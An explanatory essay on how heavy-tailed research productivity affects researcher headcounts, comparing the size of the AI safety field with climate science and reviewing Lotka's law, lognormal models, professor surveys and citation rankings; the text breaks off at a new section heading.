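# Heavy-Tailed Research Productivity and Quality-Adjusted Researcher Headcounts

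## What researcher headcounts are used for and what they assume

A researcher headcount is the number of people working on a problem or in a field. Funders, career advisers and scientists choosing a subject use it to judge how much attention a problem already gets and how much one more person could add. A raw headcount counts each person as one, which is a strong assumption because research output is very uneven. A small minority of researchers usually writes a large share of a field's papers and receives an even larger share of its citations. Two fields with a thousand researchers each can therefore produce very different amounts of research. A quality-adjusted headcount is meant to correct for this by counting some researchers as more than one and others as less.

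Headcounts matter most when people compare problems. AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, is a young field with few researchers and unsettled methods, and its advocates often point to its size. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, once estimated that about 400 people were working directly on reducing the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* labels that figure a "Neglectedness estimate" and adds a very uncertain estimate of 800 people in complementary roles. *What do I mean by AI Safety?* quotes a different 80,000 Hours estimate, "a few thousand people", which 80,000 Hours compared with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy. The comparison is loose,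 because a charity's payroll includes many people who do no research, but it is meant to show that environmental problems, including climate change, already have many people working on them and AI risk does not.

The neglectedness argument is that one more person does more good in a smaller field, because returns diminish as people join. Suppose that progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on it, P = k ln N, so that every doubling of the field brings the same amount of progress. One more person then adds about k/N, which is k/600 in a field of 600 people and k/60,000 in a field of 60,000. If the two problems matter equally and are equally hard to make progress on, so that k is the same for both, the newcomer does a hundred times as much good in the small field. The logarithm is used here for convenience. Other curves that flatten as people join also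 favour the small field, but not necessarily by a factor of a hundred.

### Total effort, average value and marginal value

People who argue this way use N for three quantities. The first is total effort, the amount of research the field does in a year. The second is the average value of a researcher, which cancels out only if it is the same in both fields. Their conclusion is about the third, marginal value, which is what one more researcher adds. It follows from N only if the newcomer resembles the researchers already in the field.

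A quality weight is how much one researcher's year of work counts relative to a stated reference researcher, who counts as 1. The quality-adjusted headcount, Q, is the sum of the quality weights of everyone in the field. It equals the raw headcount times the average weight, so raw headcounts give the right ratio between two fields' total effort exactly when their average weights are equal. Inequality within the fields does not by itself distort this comparison, even if one tenth of the researchers in each field do most of the work.

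A distribution is heavy-tailed to the extent that a few very large values make up a large part of the total. For example, two fields might have ten people each. In Field A everyone has a weight of 1, while in Field B nine people have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 5.5. Q is 10 in both fields, the same as the raw headcount, but the raw headcount doesn't show that one person does 55% of the work in Field B. If she leaves, the raw headcount falls by 10% and the quality-adjusted headcount falls by 55%. A typical newcomer to Field B, with a weight of 0.5, raises total effort by 5%, compared with 10% for a typical newcomer to Field A.

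Now let the leading person in Field B have a weight of 15.5. Q is 20, the average weight is 2, and the raw headcount is still ten. Under the logarithmic assumption, with Q in place of N, a newcomer with weight w adds about kw/Q. That comes to 0.1k in Field A and 0.025k in Field B, a fourfold difference between two fields that a raw headcount rates as equally neglected. The same expression can be rewritten as k/N multiplied by the newcomer's weight over the field's average weight. So the raw headcount gives the right marginal value when the newcomer is as good as the average incumbent, and in a heavy-tailed field most newcomers are not, because a few people pull the average far above the typical researcher. Whether this changes a comparison depends on whether the gap between newcomer and average is wider in one field than in the other. (All of this ignores spillovers, the effects of one researcher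 on the output of others, which could easily reverse the verdict on Field B if its leading person makes the newcomers better.)

Headcounts also make two assumptions unrelated to quality. They treat part-time and full-time researchers alike unless the counter converts them into full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time for a year. They also assign zero value to the work of everyone the counter excludes. Most of the progress on ageing, for example, has probably come from biomedical researchers who never think of themselves as working on ageing. Nearly every problem gets this kind of outside help, so leaving it out changes a ranking only where one field gets proportionally more of it than another. That is most likely for fields with very few direct researchers.

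### Counting AI safety researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) is the most detailed public count of the AI safety field. It gives about 600 FTEs in technical research and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, for a total of about 1,100. For 2022, McAleese estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

McAleese listed organisations and estimated the number of FTEs at each. He looked at the organisation's team page, LinkedIn and what the group had published, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". For the large companies, he worked from research agendas and outputs, and included only teams working full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The technical list has 70 organisations, 67 of them active in 2025, with 604 active FTEs. The largest are the UK government's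 AI Security Institute, with 50, and Anthropic, with 40. More than half of the active organisations have five people or fewer. A student team at Harvard counts for 5 FTEs, as much as a professional group of the same size.

Readers of the post disputed the numbers in both directions. Several thought the company figures were too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, compared with 30 in the list. McAleese agreed that he could be underestimating companies that had grown so fast, and that staff who work on safety only some of the time might add a good deal to the count. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group listed at 10, counted 18. But a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge said its 25 listed FTEs cover a wide range of ethics and humanities research, of which perhaps a quarter bears on the governance of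 transformative AI. McAleese offered to lower that entry. Another commenter suggested calling the estimate the number of people working at AI safety organisations. This more modest name seems right, because the list misses university researchers who work on AI safety without using the label, in departments that do not use it either.

One objection was that the estimates for past years had risen from the 2022 version to the 2025 version, as though each update found people who had been in the field all along. The commenter inferred that the current figure might be too low by 50 to 100%, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. But part of the upward revision comes from a change in the model. In the 2022 model, each organisation grew steadily from one person at its founding, while in the 2025 model it has its present size in every year since. This inflates the estimates for past years without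 changing the current one, which flattens the growth curve. McAleese fits 21% annual growth to technical FTEs, while 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes a rise of 3,000% in eight years, from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, or more than 50% a year.

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson provides a partial count for 2026, an estimate of how many people work on safety at the leading AI companies (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*). Mentat's digest of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives a figure of roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. McAleese's technical list has 85 people at those companies and no entry for xAI. Most of the gap is probably due to different definitions of safety work. Mentat notes that the column doesn't define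 "safety", and that reports put about 200 of the staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The total may well include trust-and-safety teams that deal with abusive users.

Nobody appears to have repeated the organisation-by-organisation tally for 2026. Increasing McAleese's technical figure by 21% gives about 730, while replacing only his company entries with Olson's total gives about 890. Training programmes also produce more fellows in a year than the tally has FTEs, and the tally omits most of them. I use 600 technical FTEs as the working count for AI safety below because it is the figure with a published list, and about 900 is a reasonable high value.

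### Counting climate researchers

Climate science is a mature field with shared data and methods, and it has too many researchers to list by organisation, so counts start from publications. The largest effort is Project Cosmos, a citation database that the climate news site Carbon Brief (2026) introduced in June 2026 and used to rank the 500 most cited publications, authors and institutions. It lists more than 1.6 million authors. Compared with 600 AI safety researchers, that would give climate science about 2,700 times as many researchers.

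The way the database was built shows that the number means something else. According to Carbon Brief's *Introducing Project Cosmos*, the team began with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. It extracted every reference from the working group reports and special reports since 1990, which gave about 107,000 distinct works. It then added the nearly 1.4 million works that those cite, about 168,000 studies that cite an IPCC report, all of the nearly 52,000 studies in 22 climate change journals, and about 642,000 works that those journal studies cite. These sets overlap heavily and together contain 1,816,639 distinct publications. The team took the authors' names from the publications' records in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work.

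Carbon Brief's database includes a statistician if a hydrologist once cited her textbook in a paper that the IPCC later cited. Carbon Brief acknowledges that not every paper is about climate change. There is no cut-off date, and the oldest item is a Latin translation of Theophrastus on plants, printed in 1483. This design is sensible for mapping the knowledge that climate science draws on. But the total is far too large as a count of people now working on climate change, since it includes the retired, the dead and many who never worked on the subject. The total is also a little uncertain, because Carbon Brief's page about the ranking refers to "hundreds of thousands" of listed experts, not 1.6 million.

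To be comparable to McAleese's, a count must include only people active now. Three definitions of how closely their work must relate to the subject give very different counts.

A narrow count gives about 3,800 climate researchers. For its Seventh Assessment Report, the IPCC (2025) chose 664 authors and review editors from 3,771 experts nominated by governments and observer organisations. The nominees are a better guide to the core of the field than the 664, because somebody judged each nominee fit to assess its literature, while the number chosen reflects how many chapters the report needs. An older list is of similar size. Verheggen and colleagues contacted about 6,550 people for a survey on the causes of global warming that appeared in 2014, according to PBL (2015), the Dutch environmental assessment agency, which took part. They deliberately included some 200 signatories of statements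 against mainstream climate science. The vast majority of the invitees had published peer-reviewed articles on some aspect of climate change, according to Skeptical Science's *FAQ for the article "Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming"*. Both lists surely leave out many full-time climate researchers. The IPCC list, for example, leaves out second-year postdocs, because they are not nominated.

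**A middle count gives about 80,000 researchers.** It includes everyone who has recently published a paper with climate change as its main subject. Calculating it requires the number of such papers and a way to estimate the number of people from it.

In *Climate change science is evolving toward adaptation and mitigation solutions*, Khojasteh, Haghani and colleagues (2024) searched the Web of Science, a large index of journals, for three groups of articles: any with distinctive climate terms in the title, everything in specialist climate journals, and articles in half-specialist journals if their titles contained a looser set of terms. The search returned 129,494 articles from 1990 to 2021, including 57,351 from the last six years, or about 9,600 a year. Khojasteh later extended the data to 2024, and a newsletter article on the results, *The overwhelming growth of climate change science*,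 puts output at more than 14,000 papers a year.

Multiplying the number of papers by the average number of authors on each would overcount researchers, because the same person often writes several papers. The best available ratio of distinct authors to papers comes from a direct count. *Climate Scientists Virtually Unanimous* (Powell, 2015), a study of the scientific consensus on global warming, counted 69,406 authors of peer-reviewed articles on the subject in 2013 and 2014. According to Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate contrarians, they wrote 24,210 papers. The website thought Powell had overstated the consensus, but the dispute was over how to read the abstracts and does not affect the author count. These figures give 2.9 distinct authors per paper over two years. At 14,000 papers a year, two years would produce 28,000 papers, which implies about 80,000 people.

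The middle count of 80,000 is the working figure for climate science from here on, though it is uncertain. Powell's own 69,406 is a rough lower bound, since the literature has grown a good deal since 2014. The newsletter's running totals of 129,494 papers up to 2021 and 179,000 up to 2024 imply about 16,500 a year, which would raise the count to 95,000. Author lists may also have lengthened. The average atmospheric science paper had 5.5 authors in 2024, according to *Appendix B. Hyperauthorship data for ASJC categories in 2024*. If climate papers match that and nobody signed more than one, 28,000 papers would mean 154,000 people, so the true figure must be below that. The weakest part of the estimate is the ratio of authors to papers. Repeat authors should lower it over a much longer period, yet in *Studies of the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming as of 2016*, Powell estimated at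 least 150,000 authors for 54,195 articles from 1991 to 2015, which is 2.8 per article and hardly lower. Probably a great many people publish on climate only once, and the estimates are also rough.

**A broad count gives about 340,000 people.** It includes papers that mention climate change only in the abstract or keywords. A search of this kind, led by Max Callaghan of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, found over 40,000 publications for 2018. In *The overwhelming growth of climate change science*, Callaghan explains the difference from Khojasteh's total by saying that a title search captures work centred on climate change, while a paper that mentions it only in the abstract may still be relevant. "There is no perfect query," he said. At 2.9 authors per paper over two years, 40,000 papers a year means about 230,000 people. The number of papers found by the title search has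 grown by nearly half since then, and growth at the same pace would bring the broad count to roughly 340,000.

| Climate count | Who is in it | People | Per technical AI safety FTE (600) | Per AI safety FTE of any kind (1,100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Nominees for the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report | 3,800 | 6 | 3 |
| Middle | Authors over two years, climate change in the title or a climate journal | 80,000 | 130 | 70 |
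| Broad | Authors over two years, climate change in the title, abstract or keywords | 340,000 | 570 | 310 |
| Project Cosmos | All listed authors, all years | 1,600,000 | 2,700 | 1,500 |

If marginal value falls in proportion to headcount, as in the neglectedness argument above, one more technical AI safety researcher is worth between 6 and 570 times as much as one more climate researcher, before adjusting for quality or for which problem matters more. It is also unclear which AI safety count to use. Khojasteh and colleagues found climate policy, adaptation and public perception among the main clusters of the literature, so the middle climate count includes many people whose AI safety counterparts are in the non-technical total. But that total also includes campaigners, whom the climate counts leave out. One commenter on McAleese's post used a still wider definition, comparing his figures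 with the 690,900 FTEs in green jobs in the United Kingdom, and another replied that those are not research jobs.

The units also differ. McAleese estimated FTEs, whereas Powell counted names, so an agronomist who works on climate change one month a year counts as one. If the average author in the middle count spends half her time on the subject, the 80,000 names amount to 40,000 FTEs, and the ratio to technical AI safety falls from 130 to about 67. If she spends a fifth, the ratio falls to 27. A name count doesn't show which fraction is closer to the truth.

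As a last check, AI safety can be counted by publications, as the middle count does for climate. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, does something close to this, using a very broad definition that includes AI security and related concerns. It used a machine-learning model to sort the articles, with some false positives, and found about 45,000 on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Annual output in 2023 was about four times that of 2018. If output grew at a steady rate, around 24,000 of the articles were published in 2022 and 2023. At climate's ratio of 2.9 authors per paper, those articles would have about 70,000 authors, which would make the two fields almost the same size.

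Most of those 70,000 are not working on catastrophic risk, but most of the 80,000 climate authors are not working on the hardest parts of climate change either. Dividing 80,000 by 600 compares everyone who publishes on climate with only the dedicated staff in AI safety. Comparing literature with literature gives a ratio near 1. Comparing staff with staff gives a ratio above 6, but how far above is unknown because the IPCC nominees are only part of the climate core. The ratio of 130 is usable as a starting point, but it is biased towards making AI safety look neglected.

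## Measuring how unequal research output is

The ratio of 130 climate researchers to each technical AI safety researcher gives every researcher equal weight. Correcting it requires a measure of how unequal their output is, and the oldest method is to count papers. The statistician Alfred Lotka did this in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926).

### Lotka's law and Price's square-root law

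Lotka used two sources. One was the ten-year index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916, which covered practically all the chemistry of the period. He took the names beginning with A or B, left out companies, credited joint papers to the senior author alone, and counted the entries for each of the 6,891 people who remained. The other was Auerbach's chronology of physics, a book of 110 pages that lists only outstanding contributions up to 1900, by 1,325 people. In both, about a quarter as many people had two entries as had one, about a ninth as many had three, and so on. If y is the number of people with x contributions, then

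xⁿ · y = constant,

with n close to 2. Lotka's fitted values were 1.89 for the chemists and 2.02 for the physicists. If n is exactly 2, the share of people with a single contribution follows from the fact that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6. It is 6/π², or 61%. The actual shares were 58% for the chemists and 59% for the physicists.

It is surprising that an index of routine chemistry and a short list of great physics should give nearly the same curve, and Lotka thought so too. But the curve fits the bottom of the distribution much better than the top. He fitted it to people with up to 30 papers in chemistry and up to 17 entries in physics, because beyond that there were too few people to give steady numbers. An inverse-square law predicts that about 137 of the chemists would have more than 30 papers, and 71 did. It predicts about 42 with more than 100, and there were four. One of the four,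 Abderhalden, had 346 papers in ten years, which Lotka noted was not the work of one person unassisted. (Lotka also wrote in a footnote that very productive people were somewhat more common than the law implies. His own table adds up to the opposite.)

Smolinsky (2017), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's law*, returned to the chemistry data to compare Lotka's curve with one that starts the same but then falls faster, which is the kind of correction the data need. The law is also less general than its name suggests. Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, redid the calculations and concluded that, contrary to other investigators' reports, it did not hold for the humanities or for map librarianship.

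The most useful number in Lotka's table for comparing fields is the share of papers written by the most productive 1% of researchers, which he did not calculate. The 6,891 chemists wrote 22,939 papers, and the top 1%, 69 people, wrote 16% of them. This share can be calculated from the counts without fitting a curve. The inverse-square law alone does not determine it. Under that law, the number of people with x papers is proportional to 1/x², so their combined papers are proportional to 1/x, and the sum of 1/x grows without limit. The top share therefore depends entirely on how many papers the most productive person can write.

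The same problem undermines a better-known rule. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that if a field has N authors, about √N of them write half its papers. Under this rule, the top 83 of the 6,891 chemists in Lotka's table should have written half the papers. They wrote 18%, and it took about 600 chemists to reach half.

Price's rule follows roughly from an inverse-square law with no limit on papers per author. Among N authors, about 0.61N/x have at least x papers, so the most productive author has about 0.61N. Authors with between x and 2x papers together write about the same number of papers whatever x is, so about √(0.61N) authors, each with more than √(0.61N) papers, write half of the total. For the chemists, though, this would require one person to write about 4,200 papers in ten years.

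Paul Nicholls tested Price's rule in *Price's Square Root Law* (1988), and Kee Chung and Raymond Cox examined the finance literature in *Patterns of Productivity in the Finance Literature* (1990). Lotka's law did better than Price's rule in both. Price's rule is also hard to apply to both a field and its specialities. It implies that about 280 of 80,000 climate researchers do half the work. If those researchers belong to 100 specialities of 800 people each, it also implies that 28 people do half the work in each speciality, or 2,800 in total. Both can be true only if a few specialities produce most of the papers. The rule is still popular, including among people who argue that adding researchers to a field achieves almost nothing.

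### Multiplied abilities and the lognormal distribution

William Shockley studied the publication records of staff at large laboratories, including Los Alamos and Brookhaven. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he reported that the logarithm of a person's publication rate roughly followed a normal distribution. He explained this by arguing that publishing a paper requires doing eight things well: finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, submitting the paper, and persisting with the changes a journal asks for. If output is proportional to the product of these abilities, someone who is 50% better at each produces about 25 times as much (1.5⁸). If output were proportional to their sum, the same person would produce 50%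 more.

The factor of 25 compares a rare researcher with a typical one, so it overstates the gap between good and ordinary researchers. Suppose the eight abilities are independent, and being 50% better than the typical person at one of them is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. The variances of the logarithms add, so the standard deviation of log output is ln 1.5 × √8, or about 1.15. Someone who is 50% better at all eight is then 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, which is about one person in 430. People who are good at one of these things are probably good at others too, which would make such researchers more common and the distribution wider.

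A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed, and a product of many independent factors tends towards this shape because its logarithm is a sum. The lognormal spread, σ, is the standard deviation of that logarithm. Once σ is known, the other measures of inequality follow from it:

- top 1% share = Φ(σ − 2.33)
- mean ÷ median = exp(σ²/2)
- 90th percentile ÷ 10th percentile = exp(2.56σ)

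Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The first formula assumes that log output is normally distributed across people, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The top 1% of people are those more than 2.33σ above μ. If each person is weighted by their number of papers, so that somebody with ten papers counts ten times, log output is still normal with the same standard deviation, but its mean rises to μ + σ². The original cutoff is then only 2.33 − σ standard deviations above the mean, so the top 1% of people write a share Φ(σ − 2.33) of all papers.

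| Lognormal spread (σ) | 90th ÷ 10th percentile | Top 10% share | Top 1% share | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 12% | 1.3% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 22% | 3.4% | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 13 | 39% | 9% | 1.6 |
| 1.31 | 29 | 51% | 16% | 2.4 |
| 1.54 | 52 | 60% | 22% | 3.3 |
| 2.0 | 170 | 76% | 37% | 7.4 |

In Shockley's example, σ is 1.15 and the top share is 12%. The last column matters most for neglectedness because it compares the mean researcher with the median one. When σ is 1.31, a newcomer of median ability is worth 42% of a mean researcher, and 74% of researchers are below the mean.

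### Power-law tails

Power laws are the main alternative to the lognormal. In a power-law tail, the number of people above a level x is proportional to x^(−α), where α is the tail exponent. Doubling x always divides the number of people above it by the same factor, 2^α. In a lognormal tail, that factor grows as x rises, so the number of people falls off faster. Lotka's inverse-square law has a tail exponent of 1, one less than his n, because n applies to the number of people with exactly x papers and α to the number with more than x. If a power law holds for a whole population and α is above 1, the top 1% share is 0.01^(1−1/α), which is 10% for α = 2 and about 5% for α = 3.

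Lognormals and power laws are hard to tell apart in practice because they differ mostly among the most productive researchers, who are few. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) says that many papers get the statistics wrong and that lognormals usually seem to fit better. It recommends estimating the share of output that comes from the top 10% or 1% instead of arguing about which type of curve fits. That is good advice for comparing headcounts. The choice of curve matters more for questions about the single best researcher in a field, because a power law fitted to ordinary researchers can predict a top researcher more productive than any who exists, as Lotka's does.

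### "Heavy-tailed" as a matter of degree

The article summarises a longer literature review by Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd (2021), *How much does performance differ between people?* They collected figures on scientists, authors, film directors, company founders and people in ordinary jobs. In the cases they describe as heavy-tailed, the top 1% account for between 4% and over 80% of the total. The highest figure is for founders of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator.

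Daniel and Todd take their figures for science from a 2016 paper in *Science* by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues, who studied 2,887 physicists with long careers. The top 1% by number of papers wrote 4.0% of the papers, and the top 1% by citations received 7.2% of the citations. Daniel and Todd calculated these shares from Sinatra's fitted lognormal model, so they are a little smoother than the data. The top 10% by citations received 34% of the citations, about five times as many per person as the other 90%. People sometimes misquote this as the top 10% getting five times as many citations as everyone else put together, which would be 83% of the total.

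A distribution can be heavy-tailed even if its top 1% hold only 4% of the total. Mathematicians usually call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail eventually falls more slowly than an exponential curve. Every lognormal meets that test, even one with σ = 0.1, whose top 1% hold 1.3% of the total. Nobody could distinguish that distribution from a normal one in real data. So it establishes very little to argue that research output must be heavy-tailed because it depends on several abilities multiplied together. If output were the product of intelligence and effort, each varying by about 15% from person to person, the top 1% would produce only about 1.7% of the total. The inequality depends on how much each factor varies, and in Shockley's example the factors vary a lot. Daniel and Todd reach the same practical conclusion and advise readers not to treat "heavy-tailed" as a yes-or-no property.

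They support it with a comparison that is partly wrong. One of their tables shows the top 1% of people in medium-complexity jobs such as cook producing 3.7% of the output, almost the same as the 4.0% for scientists' papers, although cooks' output is normally distributed. But another table gives the standard deviation of cooks' output as 32% of the mean. In a normal distribution with that spread, the top 1% average 1.85 times the mean and so produce 1.85% of the total. The published figure appears to be double the correct one, as do their other shares for ordinary jobs. They do warn that they were not especially diligent in checking their spreadsheets. Papers by career scientists are therefore about twice as concentrated as meals by cooks, but that difference is still modest, so the point about degree holds.

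They also advise choosing the population carefully, and differences in population explain most of the gap between the top 1%'s share of papers among the physicists (4%) and in Lotka's table (16%). Sinatra's sample included only physicists with at least ten papers, a career of at least 20 years and no gap longer than five years. Lotka included people with only one paper, who made up 58% of his chemists. Adding many people who write almost nothing raises the top 1%'s share because the top 1% then contains more people, while the total number of papers hardly grows.

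This matters for comparing climate science with AI safety because the 80,000 climate researchers include one-time authors, as Lotka's chemists do, while the 600 in AI safety are more like career scientists. Even if output were equally unequal among full-time researchers in both fields, it would look more skewed in climate science because of the one-time authors. Dividing each field's mean by its own median would make the comparison worse, since the median climate author may have published on the subject only once. Quality weights should therefore be defined relative to the same reference researcher in both fields.

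### What professors believe about their own productivity

A paper is a poor unit of research, so one alternative is to estimate productivity without observing output at all. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) asked American professors how much salary they would give up for more research money or more time. A researcher who expects to get more knowledge out of an extra research dollar should be willing to give up more salary for it. In the simplest version, output is α times the quantity of some input, where α is the researcher's productivity. If each unit of output is worth p to her, one more unit of input is worth αp, so dividing her willingness to pay by p gives her productivity.

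The full model has two inputs, funding B and research time R, and output is

Y = α · B^γ · R^(1−γ).

The exponent γ measures how much a researcher depends on money relative to time, and it is higher in chemistry and engineering than in the social sciences. Researchers in the model also care about salary and leisure, and they can spend time raising funds. Bertolotti and his co-authors used the professors' answers to estimate these preferences together with each person's α.

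The data come from a survey of professors at the 158 American institutions that spend the most on research. Of the 131,672 people emailed, 4,388 completed the questionnaire, and the analysis uses 4,003 of their responses. Each professor considered up to four hypothetical five-year offers and named the lowest salary at which they would accept each one. The offers were an extra $250,000 in guaranteed research funding, an extra $1 million, no administrative duties, or 20 extra hours of such duties a month. The median respondent would pay 10 cents for a dollar of research funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administration.

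The survey's response rate was only 3.3%, but respondents and non-respondents had similar publication and grant records, and a statistical test based on randomly assigned incentives and reminders found little sign that the people who chose to reply were unusual. To check for careless answers, the survey also asked what people would pay for fast internet at home, which should have nothing to do with their research. Their answers were slightly correlated with what they would pay for research inputs, so the responses contain a little noise.

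Within broad fields such as the natural sciences, the professor at the 90th percentile was, by professors' own beliefs, about 52 times as productive as the one at the 10th. The ratio was about 29 within narrower fields, after adjusting for other differences between professors. For comparison, ratios between manufacturing firms are usually between 1.5 and 5. If productivity is lognormal, a ratio of 52 means σ = ln 52/2.56, or about 1.54. The top 1% of professors would then produce about 22% of the output, and the mean would be 3.3 times the median. With a ratio of 29, σ is about 1.31, the top 1% produce about 16%, and the mean is 2.4 times the median.

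The 22% is probably too high even if the ratio of 52 is right. Bertolotti and colleagues looked at the upper tail separately and found that it followed a power law with an exponent of roughly 2 to 3, both for the top 20% of professors and for the top 1%. A lognormal with σ = 1.54 has a heavier tail than that over most of the top fifth. Joining a power-law tail to a lognormal body, with the ratio kept at 52, lowers the top 1%'s share to about 15% for an exponent of 2 and about 8% for an exponent of 3. It is hard to estimate the top 1% of a distribution from its middle percentiles, which is a good reason to use the lognormal formulas only as a conversion tool.

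Bertolotti and his co-authors regard their estimates of dispersion as plausible upper bounds. Noise in the answers makes professors look more different than they are. So do resources that the survey missed, such as a good laboratory manager, because the model counts their effect as productivity. The estimates also describe beliefs, so if successful professors overrate themselves and struggling ones become discouraged, the estimated spread will be wider than the spread in what they achieve. Professors with higher estimated productivity also publish more and get more citations, which gives the estimates some support. The ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile for citations in the same sample is 56, close to the 52 for estimated productivity, but luck and cumulative advantage also skew citations.

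| What was measured | Among whom | Top 1% share | Equivalent σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (Daniel and Todd) | Physicists with long careers | 4% | 0.6 |
| Citations (Daniel and Todd) | Physicists with long careers | 7% | 0.9 |
| Papers (Lotka) | All chemistry authors, names in A and B | 16% | 1.3 |
| Believed productivity (Bertolotti and colleagues) | US professors, within narrow fields | 16% | 1.3 |
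| Believed productivity (Bertolotti and colleagues) | US professors, within broad fields | 22% | 1.5 |

For career researchers, a σ of about 0.9 seems a reasonable starting point, with 1.3 as a high value. The low value of 0.6 comes from counting trivial and great papers equally, so it very likely understates how unequal researchers' contributions are.

### Citation scores in climate science

Carbon Brief's *Cosmos 500* uses the Project Cosmos database to rank authors by how many times other works in the database cite their publications. Philippe Ciais, who studies the global carbon cycle, is first with 69,655 citations. The tenth author has 43,411, the hundredth 24,696 and the five-hundredth 13,243.

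If the scores follow a power law, rank is proportional to score^(−α), and any two points on the list give the exponent. From ranks 10 and 500,

α = ln(500/10) ÷ ln(43,411/13,243) = 3.91 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 3.3.

Under this power law, doubling the score would always leave about a tenth as many people. In the list, the fraction left is smaller nearer the top. Doubling the score at rank 500 leads to about rank 75, which leaves about 15% as many people, while doubling it at rank 100 leads to rank 6, which leaves 6%. The exponent is 2.6 between ranks 100 and 500 and 4.1 between ranks 10 and 100. A tail that gets thinner towards the top looks more like a lognormal than a power law, although 500 names are too few to tell which it is.

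The exponent of 3.3 describes how the 500 leading authors differ from one another. It gives almost no information about how far they are ahead of everyone else, which is needed to calculate a top share for the whole field. The 500 are about 0.03% of the 1.6 million authors in the database. If the same power law held for all of them, the least cited author would have a score of about 1,100, which is far too high for a database full of people who wrote a single paper. Putting 3.3 into the power-law formula therefore doesn't show that the top 1% of climate researchers receive 4% of the citations.

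Another problem is that the list includes authors who were not climate scientists. The R Core Team, which maintains the statistical programming language R, ranks 100th. Researchers cite it because they used the software. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ranks 157th, and his collaborator Amos Tversky ranks 283rd.

The largest distortion comes from reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by feeding old observations into a modern forecasting model. The second most cited study in the ranking describes one of these, the NCEP/NCAR 40-Year Reanalysis Project, and each of its twenty-odd authors gets full credit for every citation. One of them, Dennis Joseph, ranks joint 242nd with a score of 19,049. Carbon Brief also gives each author's h-index, the largest number h such that the author has h papers with at least h citations each. Joseph's is 1, so nearly all of his score must come from one paper.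 Two of his co-authors, C. Ropelewski and W. Ebisuzaki, rank 226th and 227th with an h-index of 2. Nearly 30 of the 500 researchers ranked have an h-index below 20, and many of them worked on weather data at American or European forecasting centres. Most of the other researchers have an h-index above 60.

Some of these low values may be clerical errors. The ranking relies on author profiles from OpenAlex, which sometimes splits one person into two. Carbon Brief checked the list by hand and merged the duplicates it found, but "R. Reynolds", who is ranked 239th with an h-index of 5 and listed as affiliated with National Public Radio, may well be the same person as Richard W. Reynolds, ranked 270th. Combining the two profiles' scores would put him 17th.

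Reanalysis data are valuable, and the score indicates how much climate science depends on the dataset. But it fails as a measure of one person's output because it gives each member of a large team the value of the whole project. Dividing each paper's citations among its authors would remove much of the problem, but it assumes that they all contributed equally. Nobody appears to have published a ranking of this kind for AI safety. Such a ranking would have the same problem with widely used benchmarks and software, and in a field of 600 people, one popular tool's 20 authors could fill the top 3%.

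### AI-written papers

Publication counts are also becoming less reliable. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post their papers before publication, limited each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv called the limit a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026). Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026) that submissions still rose to 42,152 in October.

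Whether extra papers make the distribution more skewed depends on who writes them. If AI tools doubled everyone's output, the top share and σ would stay the same. If they allowed everyone to write five extra papers a year, output would look more equal, because five papers are a large increase for most researchers and a small one for the most prolific. The measured skew would rise if a minority used the tools to write many more papers than everyone else, and that minority would not necessarily have the best ideas. The limit, now 24 submissions per person per year, restrains this at the very top, but it applies to submitters and not to co-authors, so the head of a large laboratory can still appear on any number of papers.

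AI safety is probably more exposed to this than climate science, because so much of its work appears first as preprints. A comparison of the skew in the two fields would be better if it used papers from the years up to 2023, before most of the growth in submissions, and gave more weight to citations than to paper counts.

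## Separating skill from luck, resources and credit

The lognormal spread of citations among career researchers is about 0.9, but citation counts are not quality weights. A highly cited researcher may have been lucky, or had more money and staff than her colleagues. She may also have received most of the credit for a result that several people reached, or published something that another group would have published a few months later.

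The corrections a headcount needs depend on its use. An estimate of a field's total effort should include the effect of money and staff, since they produce real research, but an estimate of what a newcomer would add should leave it out, because a newcomer does not arrive with a senior professor's laboratory. Both estimates should exclude luck, because one lucky paper is weak evidence that the next will do as well.

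### A personal factor and a random draw

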